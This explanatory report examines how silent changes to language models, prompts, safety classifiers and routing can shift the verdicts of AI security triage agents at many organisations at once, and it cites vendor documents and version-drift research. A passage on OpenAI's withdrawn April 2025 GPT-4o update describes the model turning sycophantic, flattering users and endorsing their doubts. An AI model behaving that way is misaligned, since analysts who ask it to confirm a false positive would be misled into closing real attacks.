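# Silent Model and Prompt Updates as a Cause of Simultaneous Failures in AI Security Agents

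## What is a silent model change, and how does it reach a security agent?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers, accounts and networks and responds to attacks. Its analysts work through alerts, which are notices from monitoring software that something looks wrong, such as a sign-in from an unusual country or a program trying to switch off the antivirus. Many alerts are false alarms, so analysts first sort real attacks from harmless events (triage). They then stop the real attacks from spreading (containment), for example by cutting an infected computer off from the network or disabling a stolen account.

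A security agent is software that uses a large language model to investigate alerts and recommend or carry out a response. The security vendor builds and sells the agent, but the language model often comes from a different company, the model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The customer is the organisation whose systems the agent protects. The agent's mistakes harm the customer, but much of the software behind those mistakes runs on computers that the vendor or the provider controls.

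A change to that machinery is silent if it goes live without notice that is early and specific enough for the customer to test it. A change announced only on the day it takes effect is therefore still silent. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, lists the problem in a catalogue of threats to AI systems. Its entry, *Silent model version, prompt, and deployment drift*, covers providers that retrain or re-prompt a model, or alter its default settings, so that its behaviour changes while the inputs stay the same. The entry describes the risk but gives no figures on how often this happens. Security products have long received updates from a central source, sometimes with bad results, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. After a language model changes, however, the agent can keep running and returning well-formed answers,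 some of which differ from those it gave before.

### The path of one alert

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, part of its Defender security suite, handles an alert named "Account compromised following a password-spray attack". In a password spray, an intruder tries a few common passwords against many accounts. Monitoring software records the sign-in data (telemetry) and raises the alert. The agent then starts automatically, assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident so analysts can see which cases it has taken.

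Next, the vendor's software prepares the question for the model. Microsoft's agents run on a platform called Security Copilot. According to Microsoft's account of how the platform answers an analyst's typed question, a component called the orchestrator plans the work and collects the data. In a typical agent, the software builds one prompt from standing instructions (the system prompt), the evidence about the alert, and descriptions of the tools the model may use. It then sends the prompt to the model, which in Security Copilot is an OpenAI model that Microsoft serves through its Azure cloud.

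The model returns either a verdict or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "fetch this account's sign-ins for the past week". The software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, often several times for one alert. When the model returns a verdict, the software acts on it. Microsoft's triage agent, for example, marks a false alarm as a false positive and resolves it, or marks a real attack as a true positive and leaves the incident open for an analyst. It records an explanation in both cases.

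The customer's administrators choose which types of alert the agent handles, give it an identity and permissions, and can pause it. For email alerts, analysts can also store corrections that the agent applies to similar cases. None of these controls prevents changes to the model that produces the verdict.

### The layers that outsiders can change

Eight layers of a typical security agent are open to change by someone outside the customer.

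| Layer | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds | Provider; the vendor can switch to another model |
| Alias target | The model version to which a general name leads | Provider; the vendor decides whether to use the general name |
| Reasoning setting | How much work the model does before it answers | Vendor, within the defaults and limits that the provider sets |
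| System prompt | Standing instructions ahead of the alert data | Vendor; a provider can add its own in a service it manages |
| Tool descriptions | Text telling the model which tools exist and how to call them | Vendor; the provider for its built-in tools |
| Safeguard classifier | A separate automated system that checks requests or answers and can block or redirect them | Provider; a vendor can add its own |
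| Fallback model | Answers when the requested model is blocked or unavailable | Vendor if it names one; provider if the vendor accepts the default |
| Serving software | Routes requests, encodes inputs and generates the output | Provider, or the cloud company that hosts the model |

The alias row depends on the difference between a snapshot and an alias, which model names do not make obvious. A snapshot is a fixed model version that a customer can request by its exact name, which traditionally includes a date. An alias is a general name that the provider can point at a different version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its names at that generation. OpenAI is open about changing the model behind `chat-latest`. Its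 *Changelog* lists updates on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, and each time OpenAI recommended other models for production use. Google offers aliases that update automatically whenever it releases a new stable model.

Even when an agent requests a model by its exact name, the provider can change the software around it. Anthropic keeps the weights and configuration of a snapshot constant, but it can alter the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each next word), and it acknowledges that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. In a more noticeable case, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026 with an image-encoding bug that weakened the models' understanding of pictures. It fixed the bug three days later under the same model names and advised developers who use images to rerun their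 evaluations. Microsoft's phishing agent, for example, analyses both the text and the pictures in suspicious emails. A vendor running such an agent on either OpenAI model would have seen its verdicts shift twice in a week, first when it switched to the new model and again when OpenAI fixed the bug.

Settings and tools can change along with the model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, does not accept the "none" level of reasoning effort or a custom temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. A vendor that relied on either has to change its configuration when it adopts the model. On September 17, Google replaced the built-in tools of its general-purpose Antigravity agent, giving several of them new names and parameters, and scheduled the old version to shut down 18 days later. Vendors that parsed the agent's tool calls had until then to rewrite their software.

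Safeguard classifiers matter in security work because the evidence in an alert often contains the kind of material they are meant to catch. On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and content from connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. A malicious script attached to an alert could therefore trigger a classifier even if nobody at the vendor or the customer wrote anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger the "cyber" category. The refusal arrives as a successful response with a special stop code, so a vendor that monitors only its error rate will not notice it.

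Whether another model answers after a refusal depends on the vendor's set-up. Anthropic's API provides no automatic fallback unless the developer asks for one. The developer can name up to three fallback models, or accept a default under which Anthropic picks the model according to the type of refusal. Anthropic does not publish that routing for each model, and its recommendations can change. The response includes the name of the model that answered, so a vendor that logs this field can see the switch. Vendors also run their own filters. Microsoft applies content filters in Security Copilot on its customers' behalf, and handles harmful content in an "annotation mode" meant to suit security work.

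### How much warning a customer gets

Providers make some changes without announcing them, and adjustments to serving software are usually among these. Anthropic tells developers who see unexpected differences under a stable model name that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause, so they have to infer the change from its effects. Safeguards can also operate invisibly. In June 2026, Anthropic's developer account promised that requests flagged for helping to develop frontier language models would from then on fall back visibly to another model; Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces the statement.

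Other changes are public, but the customer cannot refuse them. On October 8, 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, and began automatically routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A vendor that requested 3.7 by its exact name now got 3.8, as if that name were an alias. Google had done something similar in March, when it gave eleven days' notice that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On the shutdown date, it pointed the old name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so requests were answered by a different model instead of failing.

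Developers can plan for a third group of changes. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that on June 2, 2026 the company told developers it would remove several older image models on December 1. Developers had six months to run the old and new models side by side and choose when to switch. Missing such a deadline tends to cause errors, so the change is unlikely to go unnoticed.

An announced change that customers cannot refuse may be as hard to manage as an unannounced one. The announcement gives a date and a new model name, but to learn which alerts will get a different verdict, a SOC has to test the new model on its own kind of data, preferably alongside the old model. If the provider reroutes requests on the day of the announcement, the old model is already gone and the first test takes place on live alerts. The notice does help with diagnosis, since an analyst who sees odd verdicts on October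 9 can suspect the model change. It also gives the customer a reason to pause the agent, though every alert then goes back to human analysts.

Providers notify the developers who use their models, and for a finished security product that usually means the vendor. If the vendor does not pass the notice on, a change that the vendor planned for six months can still reach the customer without warning.

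### How much the agent may do

The damage from a wrong verdict depends on the agent's response authority, the set of actions it may take without a person approving each one. At the lowest level, the agent only advises. Microsoft's Copilot in Defender, for instance, suggests triage and containment steps, and Microsoft recommends that a qualified analyst review its output before consequential decisions such as containment. At the next level, the agent prepares an action and carries it out after approval. In Microsoft Perception, a system of cooperating security agents, the customer sets limits and approves high-impact actions. At the highest level, the agent acts alone. In July 2026, the security company Blackpoint Cyber introduced an agent that autonomously contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI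 SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026).

Suppose a model change makes an agent misread the password-spray alert as an attack when the employee had just mistyped a password while travelling. If the agent only advises, an analyst loses a few minutes. If it needs approval to act, someone can refuse. If it acts alone, it locks out the employee and everyone else whose sign-ins the changed model treats as similar.

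The model can also make the opposite mistake and call a real intrusion harmless. If the agent only advises, an analyst who still reads the evidence can overrule it. If the agent needs approval to act, the approval step is little help, because the agent proposes no action for anyone to review. If the agent has authority to close alerts, it closes this one, and the intruder keeps access to the account.

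Closing an alert is a form of authority that is easy to overlook. Microsoft's triage agent does it without approval, although it leaves the response to real attacks to people. Microsoft noted that none of six early Security Copilot agents takes an action that can't be undone, and a closed alert is simple to reopen, but someone has to realise that it needs reopening. Wrongly closed alerts are hard to spot because most reports are harmless. According to Microsoft, more than 90% of the emails that staff report as suspicious are harmless in most organisations, and its agent resolves these automatically. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 such reports a day, 100 of them real attacks. An agent that makes no mistakes closes 900. If a model change causes it to miss 20 of the real attacks, it closes 920, a rise of about 2% that would be hard to tell from an ordinary busy day.

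A verdict may also have effects beyond what the agent's own permissions allow. When the phishing agent is on, a separate Defender feature called Automated Investigation and Response builds on the agent's output, so a customer who wants to know what a wrong verdict can affect has to look at the downstream software too.

Attackers' speed is an argument for giving agents more authority. On December 3, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported new guidance from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, for organisations facing more attacks that use AI. Removing approval steps is one way to contain an intrusion faster, but it also lets the agent act on a wrong verdict before anyone has read it.

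## Who chooses the model inside a security product, and what are customers told?

Microsoft and CrowdStrike choose the models inside their ready-made security agents. Customers can choose a model mainly when they build their own agent. Both vendors say that the models change, but neither promises in its main product descriptions to warn customers before a change takes effect.

### Security Copilot and GPT-4.1

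In August 2025, Microsoft announced in one sentence of a monthly feature round-up that it had upgraded Security Copilot to support OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Microsoft credited the new model with a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), better interactions and "up to 50% accuracy improvements in some scenarios". The product's monthly change log lists the switch under July. Neither text mentions a test period, a way to refuse the new model or a way to return to the old one. Unless Microsoft warned customers elsewhere, this was a silent change.

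The accuracy figure is hard to use because Microsoft does not name the scenarios or explain how it measured accuracy, and "up to" gives only the best result. Microsoft also does not say whether the 50% gain is relative or in percentage points. If the old model was right in 40 cases out of 100, a relative gain would bring it to 60, while a gain in percentage points would bring it to 90. Even the smaller gain would mean that at least 20 answers in every 100 changed. More could have changed, since 25 corrected answers and 5 newly wrong ones would also produce a net gain of 20. A SOC would want to know which cases had gone wrong.

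Later model changes are harder to trace. Microsoft's change log for March 2025 to April 2026 lists no model after GPT-4.1, although the company moved its office agents to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2 in early 2026. Either Security Copilot stayed on GPT-4.1 for at least nine months, or Microsoft changed the model without adding an entry. The product's application card, in which Microsoft explains how the software works and where it falls short, has a section on models but does not give a version.

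According to the same card, Microsoft runs regression tests, which repeat the same cases to see whether anything has got worse, and compares the outputs of different GPT models. It reports "consistent or improved performance" in basing answers on the data supplied, resisting manipulation, and handling harmful content. These checks are sensible, but a SOC would also need to know how many alerts get a different verdict from the new model, and Microsoft reports no such figure with these results.

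Defender customers are further removed from the choice of model. Microsoft says in Defender's application card that Defender depends on settings made in Security Copilot, such as the choice of model. It refers readers to the Security Copilot documentation for details, but the relevant section names no version. Microsoft also lists "ongoing model refinement" among the ways it improves autonomous agents such as the phishing agent, so customers should expect the models behind these agents to keep changing.

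Customers probably cannot use the audit log that Microsoft introduced in July 2025 to find out when an agent's underlying model has changed. The log records administrators' actions on agents, such as creating, updating or deleting them, and who took each action. Microsoft's description of the log does not include model changes among the recorded events.

### Perception and continuous model selection

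Microsoft's newer security product, Perception, switches between models as part of normal operation. According to Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026), the system continuously selects the best model for each task, weighing quality, reliability, latency (the time an answer takes) and cost. Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* likewise describes an orchestration layer that chooses the model. Under this design, there may be no single date on which "the model" changes. Two similar alerts could go to different models on the same afternoon, and Microsoft could move a whole class of alerts to another model because it had become cheaper to run.

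MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding software vulnerabilities, illustrates how large such a shift can be. In July 2026 Microsoft introduced MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the first security model it had trained itself. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) reports that this model does roughly 95% of the work in MDASH, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handles the more demanding tasks. Microsoft put the saving at almost 50% compared with the MDASH configuration then on the market. It also reported a score of 96%, counting any crash as a success, on CyberGym, a benchmark in which systems try to trigger known software flaws.

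The benchmark result suggests that the cheaper configuration finds vulnerabilities well. It provides little evidence about triage, where the model has to recognise harmless events as well as dangerous ones, and Microsoft plans to use MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in many more security workflows. When a vendor trains its own model, there is no separate provider, so customers have one company to question instead of two, but that company can retrain the model as well as replace it.

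On the Perception product page, Microsoft promises to log every agent action in a form that customers can audit, but it does not promise to record which model was behind each action. Without that detail, an investigator who found a run of odd verdicts would have trouble connecting them to a change of model.

### Charlotte AI's interchangeable models

CrowdStrike adopted a multi-model design earlier. Its security assistant, Charlotte AI, originally answered questions that analysts typed. CrowdStrike's *Deploying the Droids* (2024) describes how more than a dozen small agents share this work, each pairing a model with the code for one kind of task. Some first identify the attackers, vulnerabilities or computers named in the question. A router agent then selects other agents to fetch data or write a database query. A validation agent checks the result, and a last agent writes the answer. Because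 the tasks are separate, CrowdStrike's data scientists can test several models on each one and switch when a better one appears.

CrowdStrike argues that this flexibility lets its staff limit the "ripple effects" when any one model's performance changes unexpectedly. The argument has some merit, because the design has two advantages over a product tied to a single model. If the model that writes queries gets worse, the agents that summarise threat reports can carry on as before, and CrowdStrike can replace the worsened model without waiting for its provider to fix it.

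The protection has limits. The agents work in sequence, so a router that starts sending questions to the wrong place spoils every later step. Using more models also means more changes. If twelve agents used twelve different models and each model changed twice a year, the product would change 24 times a year, though each change would affect a smaller part of it. When CrowdStrike's staff replace a model to contain a problem, they introduce another change that customers have not tested. CrowdStrike supports its claim by describing the design and gives no measurements.

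The validation agent checks that an answer is the type of result the user expects and that it rests on data from CrowdStrike's platform. So it should reject an answer that mentions a non-existent computer, but it could pass one that cites real sign-in records and wrongly concludes that they were harmless.

It is unclear what customers are told about these model changes. In September 2025, CrowdStrike's product page *Charlotte AI* described models as "transparently changed and updated". This could mean that CrowdStrike tells customers what it changes or, as "transparent" often means in software, that users don't notice the changes. The rest of the sentence, about optimising speed and accuracy, fits either meaning, and the page describes no notices or version history. A customer who wants to rely on the first meaning should ask CrowdStrike to confirm it in writing.

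When vendors can swap models, their performance claims also go out of date sooner. CrowdStrike's *How Charlotte AI AgentWorks Fuels Security's Agentic Ecosystem* (March 2026) credited Charlotte AI with "greater than 98% decision accuracy" without naming the models it used. Once CrowdStrike replaces one of those models, the figure describes an earlier version of the product.

### Products that let customers choose

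AgentWorks, the subject of that announcement, is CrowdStrike's platform for building custom security agents. It connects to models from Anthropic, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and CrowdStrike advertises "secure model optionality" for every agent built on it. CrowdStrike also sells twelve ready-made agents for jobs such as triage and malware analysis. It describes these as powered by Charlotte AI and mentions no choice of model.

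Microsoft makes a similar distinction in its office software. According to its guidance for administrators, people who create agents in Copilot Studio, its general agent-building tool, must select a model, while the main Microsoft 365 Copilot apps show when one of Anthropic's Claude models is in use. A label like this would also help in a SOC.

A customer that chooses the model takes on the vendor's role. It can decide when to switch, but it must follow the provider's notices and test each new version, and it remains exposed to changes the provider makes under an unchanged model name. Many organisations will pass this work to someone else. Accenture, Deloitte and Kroll already build agents on AgentWorks, and their clients may again depend on another company to choose the model and tell them about changes.

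Buying from two vendors does not guarantee two independent models either. CrowdStrike offers OpenAI and Anthropic models on AgentWorks. Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in Security Copilot and has tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on detection work, under a policy of integrating models from several providers into its security platform. If an organisation ran a Microsoft agent beside a custom CrowdStrike agent in the hope that one would catch the other's mistakes, both could be using the same OpenAI model.

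### How widely customers share a vendor's choice

A vendor's decision affects more customers as its product spreads, and Security Copilot's potential reach grew considerably in 2026. Microsoft had previously sold it separately, but in a notice of March 25, Microsoft (2026) told customers with Microsoft 365 E5, a premium business subscription, that their plan would include it. The rollout ran from April 20 to June 30 and included 400 computing units for every 1,000 users. When Microsoft moved Security Copilot to GPT-4.1 in July 2025, the change applied to "all experiences", meaning both the standalone product and the versions inside Defender and other tools. A similar switch today could reach every E5 customer that uses the agents.

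The agents also handle a larger share of each customer's alerts. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that Perception's Triage Agent could handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, and that customers can set triggers to start it before an analyst opens an alert. The attack investigation agent still only recommends responses such as isolating a device, so a wrong verdict does not automatically lead to a wrong action. But a model change that shifted the Triage Agent's judgement would now affect most of the queue.

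Vulnerability shielding, another new Defender feature, uses AI to choose temporary protections for computers with unpatched flaws. Microsoft released it as a preview on November 17. It is on by default and applies controls autonomously during an active attack, according to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026). Customers who kept the default may therefore have given an AI system authority to respond to attacks without ever deciding to. If the feature began to choose broader protections than necessary, it could block legitimate traffic for many of these customers during the same attack.

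### Microsoft's advice on model updates in office software

Microsoft has published much fuller guidance on model changes for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel, Teams and its other office products. This guidance does not cover Security Copilot or Defender, but it is evidence of how one large vendor thinks about the problem and how much notice it can give when it chooses to.

In *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a post on Microsoft's own blog, tannerbriggs (2025) advised customers against "a brand-new risk assessment" after a model update, reasoning that an update does not change the customer's compliance position, data handling, surrounding safety systems or product features. Administrators' settings continue to apply, and Microsoft runs its own security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews, including tests in which independent teams attack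 the system. Microsoft's account teams can supply documentation to organisations whose internal rules require a review after any model change.

According to the post, Microsoft also phases in new models, generally starting with one kind of use, such as questions answered from the web, before extending the model to others. It may first offer the model as an option. When GPT-5 arrived in 2025, for example, Microsoft gave Copilot Chat users a "Try GPT-5" switch that they had to turn on again for each new conversation. This let them compare the old and new models on their own questions before the new one became the default.

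By early 2026, Microsoft was more cautious in its notices to people who build "declarative agents", versions of Copilot that an organisation sets up with its own instructions and data. When Microsoft moved these agents to GPT-5.2 in March, Varshney (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Declarative Agents Are Getting Smarter with GPT‑5.2*, warned of "subtle changes in behavior", especially in work that relies on reasoning, formatting or tools. Varshney advised builders to check their most important workflows, perhaps the top five to ten, and adjust their instructions if necessary. In its notice to administrators, which the German IT company itelio republished as *Copilot extensibility*, Microsoft also warned that some agents might behave slightly differently, but it identified no compliance considerations.

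These positions are compatible if "risk" means where data goes and who can see it. Switching models inside the same product changes neither, and repeating a full assessment for every update would be expensive. Microsoft had moved the same agents to GPT-5.1 only two months earlier, in a default-on upgrade, according to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In May it made Claude the default in Excel and PowerPoint, and by August OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had preferred status in several applications, according to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*. Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing chief, explained the pace by saying that "every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill".

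For a security agent, however, much of the risk lies in the decisions it makes. A triage agent relies on reasoning, tool calls and well-formed verdicts, so it depends on all three things that Varshney expects to change. A SOC that followed the 2025 advice and treated the new model as carrying the same risk as the old one would skip the check that the 2026 notices recommend.

That check would also have to be larger for a security agent. Ten test cases may be enough to show that an office agent no longer produces the right kind of table. But if a new model gives a different verdict on 2% of alerts, a random sample of ten alerts would show no change about 82% of the time, and the SOC would conclude that nothing had changed.

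The GPT-5.2 update left builders little time to test. Microsoft planned to start the rollout in mid-March and finish by the end of the month, and Varshney's post appeared on March 24. Builders who learned of the update from the post had about a week before the rollout was complete, and some of their users may already have had the new model. Microsoft updated users within the same organisation at different times, which helped it watch for problems before going further. But this meant a builder could test an agent on the old model while a colleague was already getting answers from the new one.

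### What contracts and laws require

Microsoft's blog post on model updates describes a phased rollout, but customers cannot hold Microsoft to it because the post ends with a disclaimer that it is not a legal or contractual commitment. Microsoft says its security, privacy and compliance commitments will still apply after a model update, but these do not include a promise that the new model will reach the same conclusions as the old one.

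Customers have more control when a change sends their data to another company. In June 2026, Microsoft added OpenAI as a subprocessor (a subcontractor that handles customers' data) for certain Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio services. Microsoft previously ran OpenAI's models itself, but requests can now go to computers that OpenAI operates. Administrators can turn the OpenAI service off or limit it to certain groups (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Anthropic's models, offered under a similar arrangement, are off by default in the UK and for customers within Microsoft's EU data boundary. By contrast, the move from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 came with no new administrator controls, although it was the change that Microsoft expected to alter agents' behaviour.

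Europe's General Data Protection Regulation helps explain the difference. It requires a company that processes personal data for a customer, and has general permission to use subcontractors, to tell the customer before adding or replacing one, so that the customer can object. Replacing one model with another on the same company's computers does not trigger this duty.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for the firms that build products on them, and to keep that documentation up to date. This helps a security vendor understand a new version, but the provision sets no notice period for a change in behaviour and does not require the vendor to pass the information on to the SOC that uses the product.

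EU rules for the financial sector come closest to requiring suppliers to warn customers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act prescribes terms for the contracts that banks, insurers and other financial firms sign with technology suppliers. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must require the supplier to report any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels.

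Whether a model change falls under that duty depends on what the service levels measure. If they cover only uptime and response speed, a model that answers every request promptly but gets more of them wrong still meets the contract. A bank could instead agree with the vendor on a maximum share of missed attacks in a fixed set of test alerts. The vendor would then have to report any model change that might push the share above that limit, so it would have to run the test before switching models.

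## How much does behaviour change from one model version to the next?

A test before each switch is worth running only if new model versions decide some cases differently. The best-known evidence that they do is from 2023, when OpenAI offered developers March and June snapshots of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares each model's two snapshots on the same questions, using a low temperature to limit random variation. The comparison measures how much behaviour changed between two versions, not how often a provider makes such a change without notice.

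In the revised version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about the same as guessing. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period. The prompt asked both models to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its working, and its responses averaged 638 characters. In June, it usually gave only the answer, and the average fell to about four characters.

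The two models also moved in opposite directions on 100 sensitive questions that they were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. Random variation between runs does not explain shifts of this kind. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions, compared with 2.8% when Chen and colleagues ran the March version twice and 7.0% when they ran the June version twice.

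### Changed behaviour and lost capability

The first version of the paper reported a much larger drop in GPT-4's accuracy on primes, from 97.6% to 2.4%. All 500 numbers that Chen and colleagues asked about were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite".

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the original test left out composite numbers, and they ran it on 500 of them. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version usually did the divisions needed to check.

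Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, which produced the revised figures. The June version got 12 of the 500 primes and 499 of the 500 composites right, or 511 out of 1,000. If the March version again got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites to reach 84.0% overall. Narayanan and Kapoor found a lower rate for composites, probably because they had removed every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues included even numbers and other easy cases.

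Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which providers do not repeat for each update. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, affects which of those capabilities the model uses for a given prompt. The June version of GPT-4 might have done better with a different prompt, so the results do not show that GPT-4 became less capable. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI conceded only that some tasks might get worse while most metrics improved.

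The objection is sound, but it does little to reduce the risk to a SOC. After an update, an agent still runs with the prompt its vendor wrote for the old version, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that products can break when the underlying model's behaviour changes. A shift in the default guess is also especially dangerous in a triage agent. If its model began to lean towards "harmless" as GPT-4 leaned towards "composite", its overall accuracy could still look respectable. Where 90% of reported emails are harmless, an agent that labels them all harmless is right 90% of the time and misses every attack.

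### Right answers in the wrong format

A model can also improve at a task and still break the software that uses it. Chen and colleagues asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 to solve 50 easy programming problems and return only the code. The share of answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. These marks display neatly in a chat window but make the program invalid. When the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% of the March ones.

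The same problem affected an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. The software required replies in a set format, which the March version of GPT-4 often failed to use. In one case the model found the right answer, but the agent returned an error because it could not parse the reply. The agent's share of correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June.

Newer models still change format from one version to the next. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models and ran each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed stable, but responses to tasks that required JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs, did not. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra fields, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python. The test was small, the researchers ran it by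 hand in Claude's web interface, and some comparisons are between models of different sizes, so it shows that these failures happen but not how common they are.

For a security agent, the damage depends on what the vendor's software does with an answer it cannot read. The software may leave the alert open for an analyst, which gives the SOC a backlog that someone will notice, or it may treat the missing verdict as "no threat found" and close the alert.

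### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Providers test new versions before release, but they can miss a change they have no test for. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several training changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

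OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Despite this quick response, the faulty version was in use for about four days. A SOC that receives 1,000 reported emails a day would have processed about 4,000 in that time.

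The update was to a chat product, and OpenAI does not describe any effect on security software. But the same failure would matter in a SOC, where an analyst might ask an agent to confirm that an alert is "just a false positive". A provider is also less likely to have a test for a particular vendor's triage rules than for a general problem like flattery. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same model name.

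### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced a measure of these flips for image recognition, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

Suppose a security agent judges 1,000 alerts and its accuracy rises from 90% to 92% after a model change. The old version got 900 right. The new version gets 40 of those wrong but corrects 60 of the old mistakes, so it gets 920 right. The vendor can truthfully announce an improvement, but half of the new version's 80 mistakes are on alerts that the old version judged correctly. Analysts who had learned where the old version was weak would not know to check those alerts.

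*Positive-Congruent Training* counts negative flips as a share of all cases, which gives 4% here. Other researchers count them as a share of the cases that the old version got right, which gives 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. The gap widens as the old version's accuracy falls, so published rates are hard to compare without knowing the method. *MUSCLE* (2024) also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. These might matter to a SOC if, for example, an agent that used to mistake a certain attack for spam began to mistake it for an internal newsletter, because analysts may check only one of those folders.

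Real updates produce negative flips alongside overall gains. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used the same prompts to have successive models grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the results with human grades. The task resembles triage because the model reads evidence, applies written criteria and picks a category.

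When Yu and colleagues switched from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite with a simple prompt, accuracy rose by about 7 points on one dataset and 3 on the other, but 5.7% of judgements went from right to wrong. For the switch from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, the rate was 28.0%. They describe this rate as a share of the old model's correct judgements, but their accuracy figures fit only if it is a share of all judgements. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points, and 28% of the roughly 58% that GPT-4o Mini got right would account for only 16. If the rate is a share of all judgements, GPT-5 Mini was wrong on almost half of the cases that GPT-4o Mini had judged correctly.

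The effect of this switch depended on the prompt. With a longer prompt that took the model through a set of questions about each passage, GPT-5 Mini was more accurate than GPT-4o Mini, and negative flips fell to 11.5%. Two vendors with different prompts could therefore see opposite results from adopting the same new model on the same day.

Small updates can change behaviour much less. Switching from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, as Google later did automatically for its customers, turned only 2.3% of judgements from right to wrong under the simple prompt.

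Yu and colleagues also looked for the causes of negative flips in the Gemini Flash family. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the versions under study, to classify the errors and checked 50 of its classifications by hand. Under the longer prompt, a third of the flips occurred because the new version applied a stricter threshold and graded slightly relevant passages as completely irrelevant. In a SOC, a shift like this would cause an agent to label weak signs of an intrusion harmless. In another 18% of the flips, the new version reasoned correctly but gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. An analyst who read only the explanation would miss the error, while the software would act on the score.

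Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which cases would flip in small models with openly available weights, using signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer. The best signal varied with the task and the update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain (1.8 percentage points) in only one of the three examples they highlight, because the old model also brought back mistakes that the new one had fixed. Many security vendors could not use the method because it needs access to a model's internal workings, which closed commercial models do not provide.

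### Agents, malicious instructions and refusals

Agents add another difficulty, because the same version can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks and measured reliability separately from accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability.

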